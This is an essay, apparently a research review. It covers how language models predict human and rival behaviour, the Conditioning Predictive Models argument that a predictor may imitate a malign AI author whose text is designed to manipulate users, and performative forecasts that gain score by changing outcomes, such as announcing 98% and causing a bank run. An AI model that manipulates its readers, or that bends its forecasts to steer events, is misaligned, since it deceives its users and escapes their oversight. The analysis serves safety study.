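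The effect is much clearer when people deal with each other repeatedly. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with post-trained counterparts on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They measured how closely the probability each model gave to a choice such as "accept" tracked what people did. The base model tracked people's choices more closely in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received the same plain text, the base model still did better five times as often as its counterpart, so prompt format doesn't explain the result.

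The advantage depends on the players having a history:

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

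Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people approve of and what textbooks recommend. People come fairly close to the textbook answer in games played once, but in later rounds of repeated games they retaliate, bluff and return favours. For one-shot games, the forecasts of post-trained models were closer to the Nash equilibrium than those of base models, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28. A base model is therefore probably better for predicting how a supplier will react after a dispute with a buyer. However, the participants were playing against language models, usually without knowing it, and the study tested only open models.

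The two studies seem to disagree about simple choices, since Binz and colleagues found that base models were better in every area of psychology they examined. Different scoring methods may be part of the reason. Binz and colleagues scored the probability a model gave to each person's response, which heavily penalises overconfidence. The lottery comparison measured how well a model's predictions correlated with the share of people who chose each option, and this correlation can be high even if the model is far too confident. But Binz and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because post-trained models were less random than people, and found that this didn't fully explain it.

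### Simulating particular people

Predicting how a specific person will answer is harder than predicting people in general. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides data for "digital twins", language models meant to answer as a particular person would. More than 2,000 Americans answered about 500 questions on their personality, abilities and economic preferences, and the twins predicted their answers to other questions with 71.7% accuracy. People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice, and the twins' accuracy was 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. More than a dozen ways of building the twins gave similar results.

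Much of this accuracy may come from knowing what similar people say. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises an earlier project that built simulated people from interviews. On a general social survey, the simulated people matched participants' answers 83% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Adding survey data raised this to 86%, while a version given only each person's demographic details reached 74%. In economic games, where a choice affects what the players earn, the simulated people reached only 66%.

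Binz and colleagues got a more discouraging result when they gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any available diagnoses and questionnaire results. These details barely changed the predictions, even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. But they were far less extensive than 500 answers, and the models' input already included the participant's earlier choices in the same session, which may have provided most of the useful information in those details.

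A high score on individual answers also doesn't mean that a simulated population can replace a real one. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that plausible personas can still misrepresent the differences between subgroups or lead a study to the wrong conclusion. These errors could matter more to a government than the share of answers its simulation gets right.

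### World models with several players

Researchers also train world models on video to generate a game's next frames from the frames so far and the player's controls. Most take only one player's controls and treat the other players as part of the environment. In *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) built a four-player model, MIRA, which simulates Rocket League, a game in which two teams of cars play football. They trained it on 10,000 hours of matches between bots, with the controls of all four cars.

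During training, Hu and colleagues hid some players' controls from MIRA at random, so it had to predict those players from the scene alone. A car that nobody controls therefore keeps chasing the ball much as a bot would. Hu and colleagues compare this to theory of mind, but a model that had only learned the bots' habits would behave the same way without representing anything a player wants. Hu and colleagues also trained a probe, a small network that reads information from a larger network's internal activity. The probe recovered the position, orientation and speed of the cars and the ball, more accurately in larger models, but it wasn't designed to look for intentions.

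Modeling the other players as part of the scenery leads to characteristic errors. In the single-player version, a car that stayed out of view for longer than the model's short memory had often disappeared when the camera turned back. Cars also sometimes merged into the ball. MIRA largely avoids the disappearances because another player's view may still show the car, and Hu and colleagues never saw it merge a car with the ball.

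They write that multiplayer models do substantially better than single-player ones, but their comparison of image quality gave mixed results. Generating four views takes about four times as much computation per training step. With the same total computation, the single-player model produced slightly more realistic images of one player's view, and a four-player model trained from scratch failed completely. Training on single views first and then on all four recovered most of the lost quality. With twice the computation, the four-player model also worked when trained from scratch.

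*MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the players separately from the images it generates. It keeps an explicit list of every object in the game, updates the list from all the players' actions, and only then draws what each player sees. The paper compares MASS with other designs on the game Snake, using a program that reads the state of the game back from the generated images. MASS scored 0.76, and a design that predicted each player's video separately scored 0.13. The separately predicted videos almost always contradicted one another, while those from MASS never did.

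Cai and colleagues also tried storing the shared state as a dense grid instead of a list. The images looked nearly as good as those from MASS, but the score for recovering the state fell to zero, so realistic images don't guarantee that the model tracks the players' positions correctly. MASS was hardly better than separate videos at getting game events right (0.55 against 0.54). *WorldCast* (2026) takes a related approach, in which each player's computer runs its own model and sends that player's position to the others. Other players appeared in the right place on screen more than ten times as often as with methods that generate all the views together.

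A model can represent where the players are without predicting what they will do. MASS receives everyone's actions as input, and if a player's computer loses contact with the server, it leaves the other players' actions blank. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) makes the general point that an internal state can be enough to predict how the world responds to an agent's actions, but not which actions the agent will take.

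Some systems have a separate module for modelling other agents, with its own training objective. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) finds that networks with memory can learn to model other agents without such a module, but only when it matters. A predictor may therefore have no representation of a rival's goals if predicting well has never required one.

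### When the incentives are new

The rival in the pricing case faced an incentive it had never faced. The closest equivalent for Centaur is a set of experiments that were not in its training data. The table shows the typical probability each model assigned to people's actual responses, calculated as before.

| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
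| Searching for treasure | Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choosing between uncertain rewards | Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Law school admission questions | Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None |

The first two results are impressive, but the participants were still trying to collect as much reward as possible, as in the training experiments. The third is weaker than it looks, because if the questions had the usual five answers, giving each the same probability would have scored 20%. Better evidence comes from six other kinds of experiment, including economic games and moral decisions, where people have to weigh different things against each other. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted behaviour well in all of them, while smaller models and those without the extra training did so less consistently. *Small Foundation Models of Human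 Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) likewise finds that larger models have little advantage on familiar experiments but do better on unfamiliar ones.

Tests on individuals are narrower. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) predicted how 30 new people would respond to 20 new products, which is close to what a firm wants to know. But training and testing used the same pricing task, and the paper doesn't claim that its method would work for other kinds of questions.

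MIRA shows what can happen when the training data contain only one way of behaving. The bots in its training data open almost every match by boosting towards the ball. When a person plays and decides to wait, the model sometimes makes the car boost anyway. In about forty minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted around 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded. The model received the player's controls as input but still reproduced the bots' habit, much as the count of past price cuts gave 10% whatever the firm charged.

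Richens and colleagues prove that capable agents contain world models, but they assume that the probabilities governing the environment never change. A rival that learns from the firm's behaviour breaks this assumption, so an AI could be very good at reaching goals in a stable market and still have no accurate model of how the rival would adapt.

Agents that aren't human are even harder to predict. In one experiment, participants had to predict the choices of either another person or an artificial agent in simple economic games. When Centaur took the participant's place, it predicted the person's choices correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent's 35% of the time. The human participants had shown the same pattern, so Binz and colleagues count this as a success for a model that is meant to imitate people. It would be a serious weakness if a firm used the model to predict a rival that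 sets its prices by algorithm.

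## When a hostile AI is the likeliest source of the predicted answer

A rival that sets its prices by algorithm is at least a known participant in the firm's forecast. A language model may also have to predict an author whom nobody has mentioned, because it infers from a text what sort of writer probably produced it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a small example. GPT-3.5 wrote a short essay on the future of AI, and when it then completed the line "This article was written by", it answered "an AI writer". When the same line came before the essay, it gave the name Sophia. Perhaps the essay read like the work of a machine, or perhaps such a line rarely comes at the end of an article unless an AI wrote it. (OpenAI had also trained this version to follow instructions, which may have made it readier to mention AI.)

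### From an unlikely text to a malign author

This leads to a much larger worry in the paper. In its main example, a user wants research that humans haven't managed to do, such as a full solution to the problem of aligning AI with human goals, and asks a predictor for the text of a paper that reports the solution one year from now. To answer, the predictor has to estimate how such a paper would most likely come to exist. Humans might write it, but probably not within a year. Or a malign AI might write something that looks like a solution, because it expects people to ask a predictor for exactly this text and act on it. If the malign AI is the more likely source, a predictor that works perfectly will output its best guess at a text designed to manipulate the user.

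A predictor can imitate a hostile AI without being superintelligent, as long as it understands that malign AIs could exist and might try to deceive people. Any informed person understands this today. A human researcher who tried hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write would fall well short, but following the resulting advice would still be foolish. A weak predictor's imitation would presumably be less persuasive than a strong one's, so the danger grows with the predictor's ability.

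A predictor can treat a malign AI as the possible author of a text even if no such AI exists. A sensible predictor gives some small probability to one existing, and a text that humans would hardly ever produce raises that probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that predictions of malign superintelligence should appear before any real one does.

An AI author is becoming more likely because AIs write a growing share of all text and are getting better at things people used to do best. The paper's example is an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would have been human, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer.

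The same has since happened in mathematics. In mid-2025 AI systems matched the best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026 they had become superhuman at solving open problems, as djbinder (2026) describes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. On 6 October OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI counts 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's internal Claude models. A predictor trained on text from late 2026 should therefore attribute an unexplained proof of a famous conjecture to an AI, much as it would a superb game of chess.

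But these results show only that an AI is often the best explanation of outstanding work, not that a malign AI is. People asked for these proofs and published them openly as AI work.

### The odds

Let $m$ be the predictor's probability that a malign AI already exists and can fake any observation the user might ask for. Let $q$ be the probability that humans produce the text if there is no such AI. The malign AI produces it with probability 1, by assumption, so the odds of a malign author are $m$ to $(1-m)q$, and

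$$P(\text{malign} \mid \text{text}) = \frac{m}{m + (1-m)\,q}$$

With $m = 0.0001$, the results are as follows:

| Chance that humans produce the text ($q$) | Chance of a malign author |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 91% |
| 0.000001 | 99% |

The two explanations are equally likely when $q = m/(1-m)$, which is almost exactly $m$ if $m$ is small. To keep the chance of a malign author below some limit $r$, the user needs

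$$q \geq \frac{1-r}{r} \cdot \frac{m}{1-m}$$

To limit the chance that the malign AI wrote the text to 1%, the text must be about 99 times as likely as the malign AI is to exist. If $m = 0.0001$, the user can't safely ask for anything with a probability below about 0.0099. Adding conditions to the prompt doesn't help, because an AI that can fake anything meets all of them, while each one makes it less likely that a human wrote the text.

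How much risk is worth taking depends on the alternative. The calculation above follows james.lucassen and evhub (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, who compare asking a predictor with carrying out a plan in reality. Suppose a research plan has a chance $c$ of success. People can attempt it, or they can ask for the text that would exist if it had succeeded and hope that the author is human. Asking is the better choice if

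$$m < \frac{1-c}{2-c}$$

Asking is better if $m$ is below about 50% for a plan with a 1% chance of success, or below 9% for a plan with a 90% chance. If $m = 0.0001$, asking under the 1% plan gives a 99% chance of a human-written solution.

This partly answers an objection that *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises against its own approach. The objection is that predicting the future is dangerous if malign AIs are likely to arise, and that if they are unlikely to arise, people are fairly safe even without a predictor. The comparison shows that a predictor could still be very useful in the second case, when the main danger is that research takes too long. But the comparison assumes that the predictor can write the solution and that a human-written solution would work.

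The risk also depends on the predictor's values of $m$ and $q$, not the user's. A user might think that humans have a 1% chance of producing some text, while the predictor knows of an obstacle and puts the chance at 0.001%. The user would then expect a 1% risk but face a 91% risk. For future events, the user could ask the predictor for its probabilities first. This is much harder if the question is about an alternative version of the present.

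### Mistakes, hoaxes and harmless AIs

The formula allows for only two kinds of author, but most papers that claim to solve a famous problem are wrong. Suppose the probability of a mistaken or fraudulent paper is 0.001, the probability of a genuine human one is 0.00001, and $m$ is still 0.0001. Then about 90% of the predictor's answers will be useless, 9% malign and 1% genuine.

Asking for more evidence, such as signed endorsements from leading experts, would filter out most of the useless papers but make it much more likely that a malign AI wrote the one the user receives. Suppose every genuine solution would receive endorsements, only 1% of mistaken ones would, and a malign AI could fake them. Requiring endorsements would then cut the share of mistaken but harmless papers from 90% to 8% and raise the share of genuine ones to 8%, but it would also raise the malign share from 9% to 83%.

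Harmless AIs lower the malign share. If there were a 1% chance that a well-behaved AI would write a genuine solution, the malign share would be only about 1%. The mathematical results of 2026 make outstanding work much less surprising, but they also give a predictor more reason to believe that somebody has built a malign AI capable of it.

### Taking many samples

At $q = 0.01$, a single answer has a 1% chance of coming from a malign author. Across 100 independent answers, the chance that at least one does is 63%. To keep the total risk at 1%, the risk per answer could be at most about 0.01%, which equals $m$. That would limit the user to asking for texts that humans were practically certain to write anyway.

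The draws may not be independent from the user's point of view, though. The predictor might assign a probability near 0 or 1 to a malign AI existing, without the user knowing which. In that case either all the answers are malign or none are, so the hundredth adds no risk. As james.lucassen and evhub point out, a malign AI could counter this by avoiding leaving traces on the internet, which would keep the predictor uncertain and make its answers vary.

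Another idea is to ask the same question several times and take a majority vote. If three answers are independent and each has a 1% chance of being malign, the chance that two or more are malign is about 0.03%. But this works only if a single malign answer does no harm before the votes are counted.

### Can a malign AI fake anything?

The risk depends heavily on the assumption that the AI is certain to meet the user's condition. If it does so only with probability $f$, the odds of a malign author become $mf$ to $(1-m)q$. With $q = 0.00001$ and $f = 0.001$, the risk falls from 91% to 1%.

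There are two reasons to think $f$ might be small. The AI would have to know, perhaps years in advance, what users of predictors will ask for. It would also need an unusual motive, because in the predicted world it has already taken over and gains nothing there from a fake research paper. It would write one only to influence people in some other possible world who consult a predictor. Lucassen and evhub argue in their post that an AI with enormous resources might consider this worthwhile because faking research would use so few of them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that many malign AIs wouldn't bother, but points out that the danger remains as long as some would.

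Adam Jermyn, a co-author of that paper, suggested in a comment on the post that users could make themselves harder to anticipate. They could prepare ten conditions that would each serve their purpose and pick one at random. The AI would have to guess which one they picked, so $f$ would be at most 0.1.

Lucassen replied with a counterexample. The conditions must be mutually exclusive, or the AI could meet them all. With four conditions, each with a natural probability of 1/8, a user might pick one at random. The AI guesses it with probability 1/4, twice its natural probability, so the odds of a malign author double. But the user could instead ask for a world in which any one of the four holds. That has a natural probability of 1/2, so it also doubles the odds, and it is just as useful. Jermyn agreed that, in practice, users should ask for the least specific condition that will do. Lucassen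 added that he would want a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising altogether.

### Choosing a safer world to predict

One proposed remedy is to ask only about the near future, which leaves little time for anyone to build a malign AI but also gives humans less time to do the work. Suppose that $m$ is 0.0001 today and that the predictor forecasts a rise of 0.0001 a year. Suppose also that humans have a 1% chance of solving the problem within twenty years and a 0.001% chance of solving it within one. The risk is then 17% for a question about the next twenty years and 95% for a question about next year.

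Another option is to describe a world in which AI progress has stalled. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests a disaster that destroys chip factories, a steep rise in the price of computing, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. The user only wants the text that researchers would write in the decades after such an event, so nobody has to want the event itself.

In the twenty-year example, an immediate halt to AI progress would keep $m$ at 0.0001. If the predictor considers such a halt 30% likely, the odds of a malign author are 0.0001 to 0.3 × 0.01, and the risk falls from 17% to about 3%. But if the halt requires a war that the predictor considers only 1% likely, the odds are 0.0001 to 0.01 × 0.01, and the risk rises to 50%. A halt helps only if the predictor considers it fairly likely, because a malign AI that already exists could fake news of it.

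Instead of excluding AIs, the user could try to ensure that any AI author is friendly, for example by describing a world in which all the major developers have adopted a particular safe method. This requires some idea of which methods are safe, and a user who knew that could use the method directly. The prompt could instead describe things that are hard to achieve in reality, such as much closer cooperation between developers. It could also include announcements that a method has worked, without giving the details. These will make the predictor more confident in the method if it is unsure, but if it is certain that the method fails, it will infer that the people making the announcements are mistaken or that somebody is manipulating them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends this approach mainly as a backup in case a prompt meant to exclude AIs fails.

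### Models trained on old text

A predictor trained only on text written up to a certain date will estimate $m$ as a person at that date would have. If an earlier cutoff reduced $m$ from 0.0001 to 0.0000001 and left $q$ at 0.00001, the risk would fall from 91% to 1%.

When *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposed this in 2023, it expected such models to be much less capable, because they would have less text to learn from. Researchers have since built a number of them, mostly to study history or to test forecasting methods without letting the model see the outcome:

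| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Text available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| DatedGPT | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per model |
| PIT-4B | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens |

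The details of Ranke-4B come from the overview in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish. The details of the twelve yearly models come from *DatedGPT* (2026).

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, compared talkie with a twin of the same design, trained with the same amount of computation but on modern web pages. Talkie did about as well on basic language and arithmetic but worse overall, even after excluding questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. After seeing some examples, it could write only the simplest computer programs. One cause of its weaker performance is poor scanning. In a separate test, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Levine and colleagues estimate that there is enough historical text to train a model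 about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was far less capable than the systems that produced the 2026 proofs.

Some of the measured gap reflects style. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the prose of the 1800s. The modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%, while talkie stayed at about 52%. Lack of knowledge is a bigger problem. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, the conversational version of talkie scored 23% for knowledge on questions about the past, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98%.

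Later cutoffs reduce a model's performance less. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model loses very little from leaving out text written after its cutoff. The 2024 version of the paper's model, PIT-4B, averaged 58% on seven standard tests, compared with 69% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of the same size. It came close on some tests but was at least 20 percentage points behind on school science. Since a 2024 cutoff excludes hardly any text, most of this difference must come from how the models were trained. A cutoff of about 2020 would probably be the most useful for safety, because plenty of text existed by then and AIs had written little of it.

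An early cutoff also reduces $q$, and the risk depends on the ratio of $m$ to $q$. A model trained only on text up to 1930 would assign little probability to a malign superintelligence or to a paper on AI alignment. The user could instead train on all available text and then ask about an invented past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But the training data would show that no such war took place, so the model might treat the document as fiction or as evidence that a superintelligence had manipulated the record.

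### Keeping AI text out of the training data

Besides using dates, developers could exclude AI authors by training on recent text after removing everything an AI wrote. The training data would still include a great deal about AIs but none of their output, so the model might learn that the "camera" behind the data never records an AI's words.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises three objections to filtering AI text out of the training data so that a model learns never to predict an AI. If any AI text gets through the filter, that rule no longer fits the data. Even with a perfect filter, nobody knows how to ensure that a model learns this rule rather than another that fits equally well. And a malign superintelligence could get around the rule by persuading humans to write what it wants.

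The historical models provide some evidence on the first objection, since documents should be easier to filter by date than by authorship. Levine and colleagues trained a program to recognise anachronisms and removed the documents it flagged, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues tested the models on more than a thousand events from after their cutoffs. They found knowledge of up to 0.9% of the events in talkie and up to 0.6% in TypewriterLM, depending on how strictly they marked the answers. They traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a library catalogue that dated every volume of a journal by the year the journal began.

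These rates are low partly because the models recall so little in general. Under the stricter marking, the best version of TypewriterLM recalled only 6% of the events from *before* its cutoff, and talkie recalled 35%. A more capable model would probably use more of whatever had leaked into its training data.

Modern AI also influences historical models during later training. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and an early version began to answer in bullet points. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They limited each of TypewriterLM's practice answers to words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a few basic words such as "the", but Claude still wrote the first thousand questions. A developer who wanted a model with no trace of AI authorship would have to do this work by hand or with another historical model.

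### Splitting the task

Users can also divide a difficult project into parts that humans could plausibly finish. Suppose a project has two independent halves and humans have a 0.001 chance of completing each. If the user asks for both at once, $q$ is 0.000001 and the risk is 99%. Asking for each half in a separate prompt lowers the risk to 9% per answer, and the chance that both authors are human is then 83%.

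The gain disappears if the second half depends on the first. The user would then have to include the first answer in the second prompt, so the predictor would be modeling a world in which one improbable result had already appeared and another was about to follow. The probabilities multiply again, and the risk returns to 99%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* is therefore pessimistic about most schemes that feed a model's answers back into it. After enough rounds, the predictor might correctly infer that a predictor like itself wrote the earlier text, but it might also infer that this other predictor was malign.

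Splitting a project also requires more samples. A hundred equally difficult parts would carry the risk of a hundred samples, so splitting helps only if each part is much more likely than the whole. Users can't divide much of the most valuable research, because it takes years of work in which each step builds on the last.

### Accepting only checkable proofs

Users could also accept that the author may be malign and ask only for answers it can't abuse, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that this is unlikely to work, because people can't formally verify most of what they want from an AI, and because any checking system is likely to have weaknesses.

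The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a demanding test of such a system. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland used the AI tool Claude Code to run the checks, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files passed.

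Hardly anybody had to read the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. That is frustrating for mathematicians but suits this remedy, because a malign author can't manipulate people who never read its text.

A malign author would look for errors in the checkers instead. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that researchers using AI found a brief spike of these errors in 2026, including some in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to. The Lean community now has 36 checkers. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. A malign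 author would have to get the same invalid proof past all the checkers.

Proving the wrong statement might be easier than proving the right one. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues note that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A proof checker can't detect a mismatch. For famous conjectures, experts can write the formal statement in advance, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has a formal statement of "this AI is safe" or "this pricing plan will succeed", so the first of the paper's doubts still applies to most questions.

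### Asking for less

The simplest remedy is to ask only for what humans could plausibly have written. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends that users never ask for more than the model can deliver, because a more ambitious prompt makes it more likely that a hostile AI is the predicted author, without improving the answer. Users could write a series of prompts, each describing a less likely achievement than the last, and stop when the answers no longer improve. They might start by asking how to use a predictor safely, since humans are more likely to solve that problem than all of alignment.

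This limits how useful a predictor can be. The paper proposes using careful prompts to get work better than a typical person's, and perhaps as good as the best any group of humans could do. For anything better, the predictor would treat an AI as the almost certain author, whatever the prompt contained. In 1990, when humans were still the best players, a user could have requested the strongest chess in the world without exceeding this limit. By late 2026, the limit would rule that out, along with probably some of the best mathematics. Developers who ignored the limit could offer their customers both.

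## Forecasts read by the people they are about

Even when a predictor models everyone involved correctly, its forecast can cause problems by changing what they do once they read it. If a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their savings and bring the bank down. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "performative" for predictions that influence what they predict. In the paper's example, a lender decides that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

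### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a predictor publishes a probability $p$ that depositors will start a run on a certain bank. If $p$ is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and a run happens with probability 0.05. If $p$ is 0.3 or more, they panic and a run happens with probability 0.98. A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once everyone has reacted to it. This example has two, 0.05 and 0.98, and a predictor could honestly announce either.

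They don't score equally well, though. Developers often train and judge predictors with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true probability is best, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule is the Brier score, which charges a loss of $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If $q$ is the true probability after people have read the forecast, the expected loss is

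$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to explain the problem. The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is small when the outcome is nearly certain. A weather forecaster can't change the second term, but the bank's predictor can. Both fixed points have zero error, so the expected loss equals the variance, which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 at the 5% forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 at the 98% forecast. A predictor that picks the forecast with the best expected score will therefore announce 98% and cause the run, even though nobody gave it a goal involving the bank.

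Ordinary training on past events doesn't directly reward a model for influencing outcomes through its forecasts, because a new forecast can't change an old outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways a model could come to do this anyway. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between firms might favour models whose forecasts tend to come true. Or a model that learned to pursue accuracy on historical data might keep pursuing it once people read its forecasts. This last possibility is a reason to look closely at training that ignores the effects of deployed forecasts.

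### When an honest forecast scores worse

In the bank run, the best-scoring forecast is at least true. Often it isn't. Suppose a candidate wins an election with probability $q = 0.3 + 0.5p$ when the predictor announces $p$, perhaps because donors like to back a winner. The only fixed point is 0.6. Substituting for $q$ in the expected loss gives

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q) = p^2 - 2pq + q = 0.3 - 0.1p$$

The loss keeps falling as the announced probability rises:

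| Announced probability | True probability | Loss from error | Loss from variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

So the predictor does best by calling the candidate certain to win, knowing that the real chance is then 80%.

A different scoring rule won't solve this in general. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) considered rules under which the truth is the only best report when forecasts have no influence. They proved that for every such rule, some pattern of reactions makes a dishonest forecast score best, even if there is only one fixed point and people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence. They also showed that for a pattern drawn at random from a broad class of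 smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0.

The size of the error depends on how strongly people react. Let $L$ be the most that the true probability can change per unit of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

$$|p - q| \le L\,\left|p - \tfrac12\right|$$

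In the election, $L$ is 0.5 and the predictor announces 1, so the error can be at most 0.25, and it is actually 0.2. If the candidate's chance were $0.48 + 0.2p$ instead, the fixed point would still be 0.6, but the predictor would announce about 0.63 and the candidate's actual chance would be about 0.61.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small if one knows a limit on $L$. But under these rules, the penalty for a small misreport varies enormously with the probability. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. They also proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this variation, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

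They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear reactions and the Brier score. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases, the distance was above 0.138. These reactions are artificial, so the figures are weak evidence of how far off a forecast of a real election would be.

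One way to remove the incentive is to train the predictor on the outcomes of its previous forecasts, treating those outcomes as given. If its first forecast in the election example is 0, the resulting success rate is 0.3. Forecasting 0.3 then produces 0.45, forecasting 0.45 produces 0.525, and so on towards 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. In the bank run, a predictor that starts below 0.3 settles at 0.05 and one that starts higher settles at 0.98, so an arbitrary starting point determines whether there is a run, though at least the predictor doesn't choose the outcome.

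Another way is to pay forecasters for accuracy after subtracting the variance. Boeken and colleagues show how to do this when $n$ people receive the same forecast $p$. If a share $r$ of them experience the event, the loss is

$$(r - p)^2 - \frac{r(1-r)}{n-1}$$

On average this equals $(p-q)^2$, so an honest forecast is best and all fixed points score the same. A lender with thousands of borrowers could use this method, but it doesn't help with an election or a bank run, because each happens only once.

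### Accurate forecasts can still do harm

Some questions have no fixed point. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A predictor that retrains on recent outcomes will swing back and forth across the threshold. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, because that is as close to 90% as a forecast can get without triggering extra care, and it leaves all these patients without that care.

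Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that such forecasts can exist. But these theorems assume that people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, and the hospital's reactions do not change smoothly.

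Perdomo shows that a predictor can get around this by randomising, as the reflective oracle did with a program designed to contradict it. However abruptly people react to a forecast, an efficient algorithm can find forecasts that pass a chosen collection of statistical checks. In the hospital, for instance, the predictor could announce a 70% risk of death for five patients in seven and 70.1% for the other two. The first group's actual risk is 90%, and the second group's is 20% because they get extra care. Overall, 70% die, so the forecasts pass a check that treats 70% and 70.1% as the same, even though extra care for everyone would have cut deaths to 20%.

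Perdomo accepts that such forecasts are often undesirable, and proves that they can even have the highest squared error of any available forecasts when each is scored against the outcomes it produces. One response is to judge forecasts partly by whether they lead to good outcomes. This makes sense for a health agency that knows which outcomes it wants. It is riskier for a general-purpose oracle, because its developers would have to specify good outcomes for every question, a task that oracles were partly meant to avoid.

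### Forecasts for each possible response

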